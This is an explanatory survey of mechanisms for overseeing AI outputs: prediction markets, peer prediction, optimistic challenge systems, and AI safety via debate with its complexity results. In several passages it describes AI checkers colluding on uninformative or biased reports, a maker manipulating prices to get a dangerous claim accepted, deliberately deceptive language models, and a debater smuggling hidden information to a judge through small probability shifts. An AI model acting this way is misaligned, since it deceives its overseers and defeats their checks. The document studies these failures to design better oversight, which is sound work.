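These theorems don't give a date by which the prices become accurate, and no general formula could. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any margin, a date by which the price would be within that margin of 1 dollar if the statement had a proof. The price of an unprovable statement settles below 1 dollar, so for a small enough margin, it would be too low at some point after that date. A proof search would eventually confirm any provable statement. Running the price check and the proof search together would therefore reveal whether any given statement has a proof, which is known to be impossible for a program to do for arithmetic.

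The criterion also allows bad prices on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a market could set every price to zero on day 23 and still satisfy it. An overseer who has to decide on day 23 whether to release a new drug therefore has no guarantee that the prices are accurate. Long-run accuracy is more useful for a stream of small claims, where an occasional mistake does little harm, than for a single claim where a mistake could be disastrous.

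The theory also assumes a sound proof search. If the full check is a human expert with a consistent bias, traders earn money by predicting the biased verdicts, and prices move towards those verdicts instead of the truth. Contradictory verdicts are worse. If an expert approves both a claim and its opposite, no world is consistent with all the verdicts, so no trader can count as exploiting the market and any prices satisfy the criterion. A market based on human judgment would need a way to treat verdicts as evidence that could be wrong.

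Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. The algorithm searches for prices by brute force and cannot concentrate on the claims that matter for a decision. An overseer with a limited budget cannot use the market to choose which claim to check next. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and no useful estimate of how much computing such a reasoner needs for a given task.

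A real market would also have traders with outside interests. A maker that earns more when its claim has a high price may be willing to buy shares in it at a loss. In the theory, each trader's budget limits its losses, so manipulation cannot distort prices forever. But a trader with a large budget might distort one price long enough to get a dangerous claim accepted.

Parts of the design are useful without the full algorithm. An overseer can pay for partial results, such as a proof that one of two modules has a bug, because such results change the minimum value of traders' holdings. It can also limit the total stake on claims that depend on the same unsettled assumption.

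### Learning from the rewards of decisions

Logical induction assigns probabilities but does not choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a related idea to an agent that makes decisions and receives rewards. Its hypotheses are efficient programs that recommend choices and predict the resulting rewards. Roughly, a rational agent has to test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones that deliver the high rewards they predict.

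Suppose that every day an agent can either take 60 cents or make a bet that pays 1 dollar if a hard-to-calculate digit is even. One hypothesis always recommends the bet and predicts a payoff of 90 cents. The agent earns only 50 cents on average by following it, so it stops doing so except for occasional tests. If another hypothesis can predict the digits, it can recommend the bet when the digit is even and the 60 cents when it is odd. Following this hypothesis earns the agent about 80 cents on average, and an agent that tests it often enough will learn to follow it.

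Such an agent learns from the results of its choices, so nobody has to establish the truth of every claim. That could suit an overseer who only wants to know which of an AI's recommendations to act on. However, the agent also has to keep testing bad advice, which is a serious problem when one test could do lasting damage. It also has to receive its rewards, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, note that the decision problems in this line of work depend on questions that are answered by a fixed date.

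Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem* about the strategies that several of these agents can converge to when they interact. Theorems of this type usually show that many outcomes can be stable, so we have no reason to assume that two AIs that learn this way would settle on honesty.

### Claims that no date settles

Some claims have no date by which they must settle. "Bob will die" settles only if it is true, and "Bob is immortal" settles only if it is false. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh explain how a market can handle both. A share in Bob's death pays 1 dollar when he dies. A share in his immortality pays 1 dollar immediately, but the holder must return it if Bob dies.

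A claim is harder to settle when it combines "there is" with "for every". One example is "there is a setting under which no input ever crashes this program", where the possible settings and inputs are endless. Tests cannot prove this claim, because a program that survives a million inputs under one setting might crash on the next input, and they cannot refute it, because after a million settings have led to crashes, the next might be safe. The *arithmetical hierarchy* ranks claims by how many times they switch between "there is" and "for every". "There is a day on which Bob dies" is on the first level, and the claim about the program is on the second.

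Checking only the numbers up to t on day t, and paying according to the result, does not work for every claim. For example, the claim "there is a number x that is at least as large as every number y" is false, because x + 1 is always larger than x. But among the numbers up to t, x = t passes the test, so a share in the claim would be worth 1 dollar every day forever.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment rule can work for all claims from the fourth level upward. Such a rule would be a program that gives a share a value v(t) on each day t, with v(t) approaching 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. "v(t) approaches 1" means that for every margin there is a day after which v(t) always stays within that margin of 1, which is a third-level statement. A working rule would therefore turn every fourth-level claim into an equivalent third-level one, which logicians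 have proved impossible. The same argument rules out paying a forecaster an amount that approaches the logarithmic score for its stated probability.

The problem begins at the second level. Since v(t) must approach either 0 or 1, a claim is true exactly when there is a day after which v(t) is always above one half, and false exactly when there is a day after which it is always below one half. Both are second-level statements that begin with "there is". If every second-level claim had both forms, the second level would be simpler than logicians know it to be. So no single rule can settle every such claim, but people can still settle many of them one at a time, for instance by finding a proof.

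Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use a *verification-falsification game*, adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, instead of a payment rule. A share in "there is an x" lets its holder name one x or a finite list of candidates. A share in "for every x" requires its holder to defend any finite list of cases an opponent picks. The two sides take turns until only a claim with a definite settlement date remains, and the outcome of that claim determines whether the share pays 1 dollar or nothing.

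For the program, the holder might name setting 8, and the opponent might name inputs 5 and 40. Someone runs the program on both, and the holder wins if neither causes a crash. For the false claim about the largest number, the holder might name 100, and the opponent wins by naming 101. Because the opponent moves second, it can look beyond any limit the holder had in mind, which the daily test could not do. Debate between AIs is a similar game of challenges.

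The price of a share is what traders will pay to play the holder's side. In the theoretical market, programs trade the shares and play the games. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no program in the market can exploit it and that every price converges. A share's price approaches $1 if some program can win from the holder's side against every opposing program, and $0 if some program can always win from the other side. They call this *constructive truth*. It differs from ordinary truth because a safe setting might exist that no program can find. If neither side has a program that always wins, the theory doesn't specify the limit.

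How informative a low price is depends on the claim. A low price for "there is a safe setting" is informative because an overseer has little use for a setting that nobody can find. But a low price for "there is an input that makes this AI misbehave" may only mean that no program in the market can find the input.

The cost of playing can also distort prices. If finding a safe setting takes 30 cents' worth of computing, a trader will pay at most 70 cents for the share, even if it is sure to win. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a separate market in which traders buy the services of players, so that the overseer can add this cost back when it estimates the probability. A practical version would also need deadlines, because the rules let players pass while they compute a move, and a losing player might pass indefinitely.

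The game still depends on reaching a fact that someone can check. The claim "Bob committed the crime" may never lead to such a fact, but whether it is true affects the chances of other events, such as investigators finding new evidence or office supplies disappearing after an employer hires him. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest treating Bob's guilt as a hidden variable that explains these related events. They leave open how a market would choose such variables and settle bets on them.

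## What if the checkers disagree, or no verdict ever comes?

A spot check, a forecast and a game of challenges all end in a verdict that the overseer trusts, but some outputs never get one. Experts who read the same research plan, for example, may disagree about whether it is good, and carrying out the plan won't show how the alternatives would have done.

### How often experts agree

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this kind of disagreement in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 prompts, and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

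Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss. After the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time with judgments that researchers had made with strong confidence. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with those labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The other models did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

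In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know of earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. More time would probably prevent misreadings, but it wouldn't settle how much each criterion should count.

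Disagreement limits any reward based on such judgments. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 77% implies that each expert is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% implies about 62%. An AI that always picked the better proposal would therefore match one expert's labels only about 87% of the time, even on the benchmark's clearer pairs. To score higher, it would have to predict the expert's mistakes. Baig and colleagues saw a hint of this when they showed models examples of the researchers' preferences. The models often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

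An overseer can reduce random errors by asking more experts. A majority of three experts who are each right 87% of the time picks the better proposal 95% of the time. If each is right only 62% of the time, the same accuracy takes more than 40 experts. Larger panels don't correct mistakes that most experts share, and shared mistakes make agreement seem more reliable than it is.

### Paying one checker to predict another

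When no verdict will come, the overseer can score one report against another. In *peer prediction*, a reporter's reward depends on how well its report predicts another reporter's.

Suppose two AI checkers independently read each of a maker's proofs, 90% of which are sound. Each checker judges a proof correctly 80% of the time. The simplest scheme pays each checker $1 when their reports match. But most suspected flaws are false alarms, so when one checker finds an apparent flaw, the other has only a 38% chance of reporting one. The first checker therefore earns more on average by calling the proof sound.

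Peer prediction corrects for this by turning each report into a forecast. If a checker reports a flaw, the overseer records a 38% forecast that the other will too. If it reports "sound", the overseer records 22%. The overseer then scores the forecast against the other checker's report with the quadratic rule:

| Situation | Average pay for matching | Average pay under peer prediction |
|---|---|---|
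| Sees a flaw and reports it (other checker honest) | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Sees a flaw and reports "sound" (other checker honest) | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Both checkers always report "sound" | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Because the quadratic rule is proper, a checker does best when the overseer records the forecast the checker actually believes. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium under peer prediction. Unfortunately, it is also an equilibrium for both checkers to always report "sound", as in the bottom row. If one checker does this, the other gains nothing by reporting a flaw. Both earn 0.95 without reading anything, compared with an average of 0.81 when both are honest.

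Reading the proofs barely raises a checker's earnings, even if the other checker is honest. A checker that reads them earns 0.813 on average, and one that always reports "sound" earns 0.806. The overseer could multiply all the payments until this difference makes up for the effort of reading, but checkers would still earn more in the uninformative equilibrium.

### A market that settles on its last forecast

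Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays nothing if everyone repeats the same report. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance which forecast will be the last. The final forecast r then stands in for the truth. A forecaster who moved the market's probability from p to q receives

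r · ln(q/p) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The reward is the improvement in the logarithmic score, averaged as if the event had probability r, the final forecast. Cross-entropy is the average logarithmic penalty of one forecast measured against another. Moving the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.25 if the final forecast is 0.9 and loses 0.09 if it is 0.5. Repeating the previous forecast earns zero. A market on whether a new alloy will survive twenty years in seawater could settle this way within a week.

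The final forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the missing verdict because the final forecaster has seen every earlier forecast and has evidence of its own. But earlier forecasters have a reason to mislead it. They are paid most when their forecast and the final one agree and are nearly certain, so they may exaggerate to push later forecasts towards certainty. The market therefore pays the last k forecasters a flat fee and scores only the earlier ones, because later evidence dilutes their influence on the final forecast.

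The right value of k depends on how reliable the evidence is. If each forecaster has one piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula shows that 21 later forecasters are enough to keep the expected final forecast within 0.01 of an earlier forecaster's own belief, whatever that forecaster reports. If the evidence points the right way 60% of the time, the formula gives 149.

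Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if k is large enough, but only under strong assumptions. All forecasters must start with the same beliefs about how the evidence relates to the event, reason perfectly, and care only about their average payment. Their evidence must also be independent apart from its link to the truth, which isn't the case for 21 copies of a language model that have read the same documents. Other equilibria also exist, including one where everyone repeats the same forecast for no pay and one where everyone swaps yes and no. Srinivasan and colleagues consider these less plausible, and say experiments are the most important next step.

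*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market where traders can submit evidence as well as forecasts. In its main example, traders bet on which of two language models is better and submit the test questions that will decide the winner. The overseer therefore gets reasons it can examine as well as a probability.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train and evaluate language models. Several participant models answer the same question, and another model, the expert, predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The participant whose answer the expert sees, called the source, earns

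ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 10% to 30%, the source earns ln 3, or about 1.1. If it doesn't change that probability, the source earns zero. The expert doesn't need to know which answer is right. The method relies on an asymmetry between participants. One who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but one who fails can't help the expert predict the right answer.

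To test this in training, Qiu and colleagues first made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then put questions from a set of about 37,000 to four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive. Finally, they trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. The model regained most of its lost accuracy without any correct answers to learn from, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

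The researchers also tested whether the scores could identify deceptive models. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of an ordinary AI judge, the judge's scores were worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Peer prediction took 20 to 80 GPU hours for the full set of questions, compared with 10 to 30 for an ordinary judge.

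The theory gives less support than these results suggest. One theorem shows that if all the models share prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and earns the highest reward of any equilibrium. Another allows their beliefs to differ if there are enough participants and experts. Suppose one answer can change the probability of another by a factor of up to 2.7, and models' probabilities for the same answer can differ by the same factor. For questions with four possible answers, about 1,470 participants and as many experts are then required for the theorem to guarantee, with 95% probability, that lying gains no more than 0.1. The training experiment had four participants and one expert. The theorems also cover only a participant that lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as an open problem.

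*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a similar idea without training. Several models judge another model's answers, and the method rewards each judge based on how its judgments compare with the others'. The paper proves that truthful reporting is every judge's best strategy, but the method is limited to factual questions. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) builds on peer prediction to compare models by how informative their reviews of academic papers are.

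### Accepting claims unless someone objects

An overseer can also accept every claim that nobody disputes and save the full check for disputes. Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) surveys, use this method to keep large computations off the main network. The maker posts a result and a deposit. Anyone can then challenge the result by posting a deposit of their own within a fixed period, often seven days for AI computations according to *Fortytwo* (2025). An unchallenged result becomes final when the period ends, and the loser of any dispute forfeits their deposit.

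Settling a dispute doesn't require repeating the whole computation. *Game of Coding* (2026) describes a procedure in which the two sides search for the first step where their results differ. If a computation has 1,024 steps, they compare results after step 512, then after step 256 if those results differ or step 768 if they match, and so on. Ten comparisons isolate a single step, which the referee runs. Neural networks complicate this because different processors round numbers differently. *TAO* (2025) allows for a calibrated amount of rounding error at each operation, while *EigenAI* (2026) makes the computation exactly repeatable, so a committee can rerun it and check whether the outputs are identical.

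Both systems confirm only that a particular model produced an answer, not that the answer is true. To dispute the truth of a proof or a research report, a challenger has to find the flaw, which may cost as much as a full check. If a full check costs $1,000 and a successful challenger wins the maker's $10,000 deposit, checking is profitable only when more than one claim in ten is false. The challenger also needs enough money for the check and its own deposit, and enough time to finish before the deadline for objections. For example, an expert who needs ten days to read a proof can't meet a seven-day deadline.

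The challenger must also trust the referee. If each side stakes 10,000 dollars and the referee upholds 77% of correct challenges, a correct challenger gains 5,400 dollars on average. If the referee upholds only 53%, the average gain is 600 dollars, less than the cost of the check. Where experts disagree as much as they did about the unfiltered research proposals, even a challenger who is sure of a flaw may do better to stay silent.

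### When nobody pays to look

When deterrence works, challengers have few false claims to catch and so earn little. If one claim in a thousand is false, a check in the example costs 1,000 dollars and earns 10 on average. Challengers therefore have little reason to check, a problem known as the *verifier's dilemma*. Once they stop, cheating becomes profitable again, as it does with a single auditor that decides when to check. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, prove that makers and checkers cannot both be reliably honest in equilibrium if checking has a cost, honest work always passes and a checker can report only "success" or "fail".

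Adding challengers can make the problem worse. If ten of them find the same error and split the 10,000 dollars, each recovers only the cost of its check, so each would rather leave the work to the others. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) concludes from a formal model that this weakness could undermine existing blockchain systems. *Fortytwo* points out that one service has processed millions of AI outputs without a successful attack. That is weak evidence of security, because a false result that nobody checked would go unnoticed.

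Planting known errors gives checkers something to find, but someone has to know where the errors are and confirm the checkers' reports. An AI developer can do this. A blockchain without a trusted party needs another method, such as a committee vote, which takes extra time and depends on the committee's honesty.

*Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes random tests in which individual checkers must show that they are able and willing to do the work. This assumes that a checker can't pass without doing the check, which is reasonable for a computation, where the checker can report an intermediate result. But no short answer proves that someone has read a research plan carefully.

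Zhao and colleagues combine planted markers with peer prediction. The system inserts markers at a publicly known rate, several checkers examine each piece of work, and their payments depend on one another's reports. If the other checkers are honest, an honest checker at least covers its costs on average, and one that doesn't look cannot expect a profit. Logarithmic payments like those in Qiu and colleagues' method would be unsuitable here, because they grow without limit as cheating becomes rarer. The design needs no trusted party, but it assumes equally capable checkers whose observations are independent, known error rates and a known upper limit on cheating. The basic model also assumes that honest work always looks honest, which fits a computation much better than a research proposal.

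A developer avoids the dilemma if it pays its own checkers for random audits regardless of what they find, and if it can tell whether they did the work.

### Errors that every checker shares

All these schemes reward agreement with a reference, whether it is another checker's report, the last forecast in a market or a referee's verdict. If the reference contains the same mistake as the report, the mistake goes unpunished.

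Suppose the two proof checkers look only at formatting, which has nothing to do with whether a proof is sound. Both report a flaw in the 26% of proofs that look untidy and in no others, so their reports always match. Under the quadratic payments, each earns 0.87 on average, compared with 0.81 for honest reading. The difference is far larger when checkers are paid for improving a prediction, as in Qiu and colleagues' method. Once the expert has learned the pattern, judging by formatting earns 0.57 per proof and honest reading earns 0.013. Qiu and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only cases where each participant has one private answer to report or distort and no shared cue.

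Language models do share such cues. In the tests with safety proposals, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same prompt. Two models with this bias would predict each other's choices well, so peer prediction would reward the bias.

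Random full checks would soon expose the formatting trick, because an expert can eventually establish whether a proof is sound. For a research proposal, the overseer may only be able to gather more opinions and compare them. The overseer's best defence is to choose checkers with different training and backgrounds, which helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

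## How does debate let a judge check only a small part of an argument?

Checkers who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can end up agreeing on a mistake. In a debate, one AI is rewarded for showing that another is wrong, and a judge decides between them after looking at a small part of the evidence.

Claim A states the exact total of the payments in 1,024 company records. Suppose record 700 shows a payment of 2,000 dollars, but Alice, the AI that made the claim, counted it as 2,300. Bob, another AI that has read the records, says her total is wrong. Alice must now give one subtotal for records 1 to 512 and another for records 513 to 1,024, and the two must add up to her total. Because the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false. Bob picks the second as false, and Alice splits that half again. The dispute narrows to records 513 to 768, then 641 to 768, and after ten rounds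 only record 700 remains. The judge reads that record, sees 2,000 dollars and rules for Bob.

The judge has checked ten additions and read one record. This costs 1 dollar, while random sampling would cost about 1,000 dollars. With a million records, the debate would take only twenty rounds.

The method works because Alice commits to her subtotals before Bob chooses, and because Bob is honest and knows which subtotal is false. If he had chosen the first half, where Alice's numbers were all correct, the judge would have found a matching record and ruled for her. The result refutes only Alice's total. If Bob proposes his own total, he has to defend it in the same way.

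### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems with a debate game on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two AIs see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. The game is *zero-sum*, so whatever one side gains, the other loses.

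"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind. A full comparison would cover weather, prices, beaches and more, but the debate follows a single line of objections. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska.

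If both debaters choose their best replies, the judge can check one line of argument instead of all of them. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching two professionals play Go. An amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Only experiments can show whether this is true with human judges, but they could prove how much a debate can decide when the judge is idealised.

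### Debaters with unlimited computing power

The idealised judge is a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The range of questions it can decide grows with the number of turns in the debate:

| Turns | What the judge can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whatever it can work out alone | Is this finished Sudoku grid correct? |
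| One | Whether there is an x that it accepts | Does this unfinished grid have a solution? |
| Two | Whether there is an x that survives every objection y | Does a player have a move that beats every reply? |
| A polynomial number | Whether Alice can answer every objection, every reply to her answers, and so on | Can the first player force a win at Go, with a limit on turns? |

The last row covers *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in this class, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally. Debates of this kind can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could try every possible debate one at a time, reusing the same memory. The result is therefore usually written DEBATE = PSPACE.

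Debate can handle such long calculations because each round halves the part left to check. A computer with 100 bits of memory has at most 2^100 possible states (about 10^30), so any calculation it finishes takes at most about that many steps. The debaters can halve the calculation as they halved the list of records, with Alice stating what the memory contains at each midpoint. After 100 rounds, they reach a single step that the judge can check.

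But Bob must know what the memory contains after 2^99 steps to choose correctly in the first round, and no real computer could work that out. The theorem limits the judge's computing power but not the debaters'. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

The halving method also needs every step to have only one correct result. If the steps involve chance, Alice can choose an unlikely result each time, so that each step looks plausible but the calculation ends with a result it would almost never produce. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural debate for such cases.

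### Debaters with limited computing power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) solved both problems for a narrower class of questions. They start with a procedure of T steps that people could check in full if they had the time, such as reviewing every clause of a long contract. Some steps require human judgment, which the theory treats as an *oracle*, meaning a source that gives answers but whose workings nobody can inspect. The debaters predict these answers from what they learned in training, and the judge asks real people.

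"Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge can afford their work:

| Party | Work required |
|---|---|
| Honest debater | About T · log T computing steps, roughly one run of the procedure |
| Dishonest debater | No limit |
| Judge | Computing time that grows with log T and the length of a question to a person |
| People | A number of judgments that doesn't grow with T |

In the simplest version, people always give the same answer to the same question. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier results it uses, and asks a person at most one question. If Alice followed the procedure correctly, Bob has no error to point to. If her final answer is false, at least one step doesn't follow from the results before it, and Bob can find that step by running the procedure himself. For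 Claim A, Alice would list all 1,024 payments and Bob would name record 700.

This version saves the judge work only if the judge doesn't have to read everything Alice wrote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore allow *cross-examination*, in which the judge reads selected parts of the transcript and all parties can question separate copies of a debater. With language models, this only requires starting another copy that hasn't seen the rest of the conversation. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, it is harder for the debater to lie consistently.

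### Judgments that vary from person to person

People often disagree, so the second version treats each judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and one step of the review excludes studies with clearly flawed methods. Alice states the probability that a randomly chosen person would call a particular study flawed, for example 75%.

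The procedure needs a yes or a no to continue, and neither debater should be able to choose it. A separate copy of each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the numbers are 0.6 and 0.7, the result is 0.3, which is below 0.75, so the procedure treats the study as flawed. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so Alice can't choose a string of unlikely results.

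If Bob thinks Alice's figure of 75% is wrong, he can stop the debate. The judge then puts the question to many people and rules against Alice if their answers differ too much from her figure. If Bob never objects, the procedure's final answer stands.

Small errors in these probabilities could still add up over a long procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that if no probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K · δ, for some fixed number K. An average over a population meets this requirement with a small K. But a single answer can change whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, much as a single false entry changes the total in Claim A.

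Alice then wins at least 60% of debates in which her claim is true and at most 40% of those in which it is false. The judge can reduce the chance of error to 1% by taking the majority verdict of about 130 independent debates.

The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with T. The constant factor is large, so with K = 1 the published formula requires about 20 million judgments to resolve one objection, mainly because the judge must measure probabilities to within about 1/600. A practical version could probably manage with far fewer, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues only needed to prove that the number doesn't depend on T.

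Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the judge's tolerance also lets Alice shift each probability slightly without losing, and that over many steps these shifts can convey a lot of information unrelated to the question. Even if the verdict is correct, the transcript may influence what the judge believes about something else. They propose that Bob also look for bias that persists over several steps, which gives the judge more to check.

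Mistakes that most people share are a separate problem, because an honest debater has to predict what people would say even when those people are wrong. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists these systematic errors as an open problem for debate.

### How many bits must the judge read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's effort in bits read. The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict when one debater plays honestly and well.

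Suppose a computer can answer the question with a circuit of s gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, then the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is

log₂ s + 3 bits,

or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates.

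For harder questions, the same method works on the judge's own calculation. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate of the kind that can decide any problem in PSPACE. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, the calculation the judge would do to reach a verdict, and Bob names a faulty gate. The judge's calculation has polynomial size, so the number of bits the judge reads grows only with log n, where n is the length of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, that any problem a judge can decide with so few bits is in PSPACE if the computer may use a polynomial-length hint that depends only on n.

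A judge can't do much better than this. Each bit it reads can send it to one of two places next, so a judge that reads b bits can reach fewer than 2^b positions. If every bit of a million-bit question matters, the judge needs to read about 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this as the approximate number read in such a debate, but the number they guarantee depends on the size of the judge's calculation. If that calculation takes n² gates for an n-bit question, their formula gives 43 bits for the million-bit question.

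These numbers leave out most of the work a real debate would require. The measure doesn't count the length of the transcript, and Alice may have to write millions of gate values so that the judge can read 23 bits. The debaters again have unlimited computing power. The theory also doesn't include human judgment as an oracle, so every bit counts the same, even though comparing three bits takes a moment and deciding whether a study has a serious flaw might take an hour.

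Even a single logical step can be hard to judge. Irving and colleagues imagine that a debate about a proof thousands of pages long ends with one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never heard of these terms might still be able to check the logic, but Irving and colleagues admit that this idea should make readers uneasy.

### Sampling an argument when the flaw is hard to find

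In all these protocols, Bob has to know where the flaw is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces one in which he only has to understand how the argument fits together. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which are true. Bob picks one at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, and Alice breaks that one down in the same way. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the one small claim that remains.

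Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 papers support a theory, and says that 66 do. If the majority is against the theory, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of picking a false one. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the theory, one false claim is enough to reverse the majority, and Bob's chance may be as low as one in 50.

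The general measure is *fractional block sensitivity*. Each smaller claim i gets a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that any set of claims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, the sensitivity is 50.

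Bob picks each claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing all her false claims would change it, so together they have a weight of at least 1. When the sensitivity is at most ρ, Bob therefore picks a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice loses immediately if she uses an argument with a sensitivity above the agreed limit ρ, even if her conclusion is true. Over d levels, Bob follows the falsehood all the way down with probability at least

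1/ρ^d.

With three levels and 99 smaller claims at every step, the complete argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom. With a limit of 4, one debate catches a false conclusion at least one time in 64, and 293 debates catch it with 99% probability. Each debate uses one human judgment. If the overseer only needs to deter Alice, a single debate is enough when her penalty for being caught is at least 63 times her gain from a successful lie.

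Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it learns about human judgments only by asking for them. If each of the d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different, a method that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε) · ρ^d queries. For a sensitivity of 4, three levels and 99% accuracy, that is 63 queries. They call their protocol *instance-optimal* because this limit applies to every argument, not only the hardest ones. The limit counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one real human judgment, but Bob may have to predict the answers to all 970,299 questions to find the flaw.

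Sampling doesn't help with Claim A. Each total depends on two subtotals, and an error in either subtotal makes the total false, so the sensitivity is 2 at each of the ten levels. If Bob picks halves at random, he reaches record 700 once in 2^10 = 1,024 debates, as often as a random spot check would. The judge had less to check in the original debate because Bob knew the records.

### When honesty is the best reply

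Suppose two debaters are equally skilled, and let h be the probability that an honest one beats a dishonest one. If both are honest or both are dishonest, each wins half the time. Alice's chance of winning is then as follows, and Bob's is 1 minus hers:

| | Bob is honest | Bob is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 1/2 | h |
| Alice is dishonest | 1 − h | 1/2 |

If h is above 1/2, Alice and Bob each do better by being honest, whatever the other does, but if h is below 1/2, both do better by lying. For Claim A, h is 1 if the honest debater knows the records. In doubly-efficient debate with varying judgments, h is at least 0.6.

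When the judge can't check anything the debaters say, h may be no higher than 1/2. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) models debaters who care only about persuading the judge and can say anything without penalty. In equilibrium their statements carry no information, so the judge does no better than without a debate.

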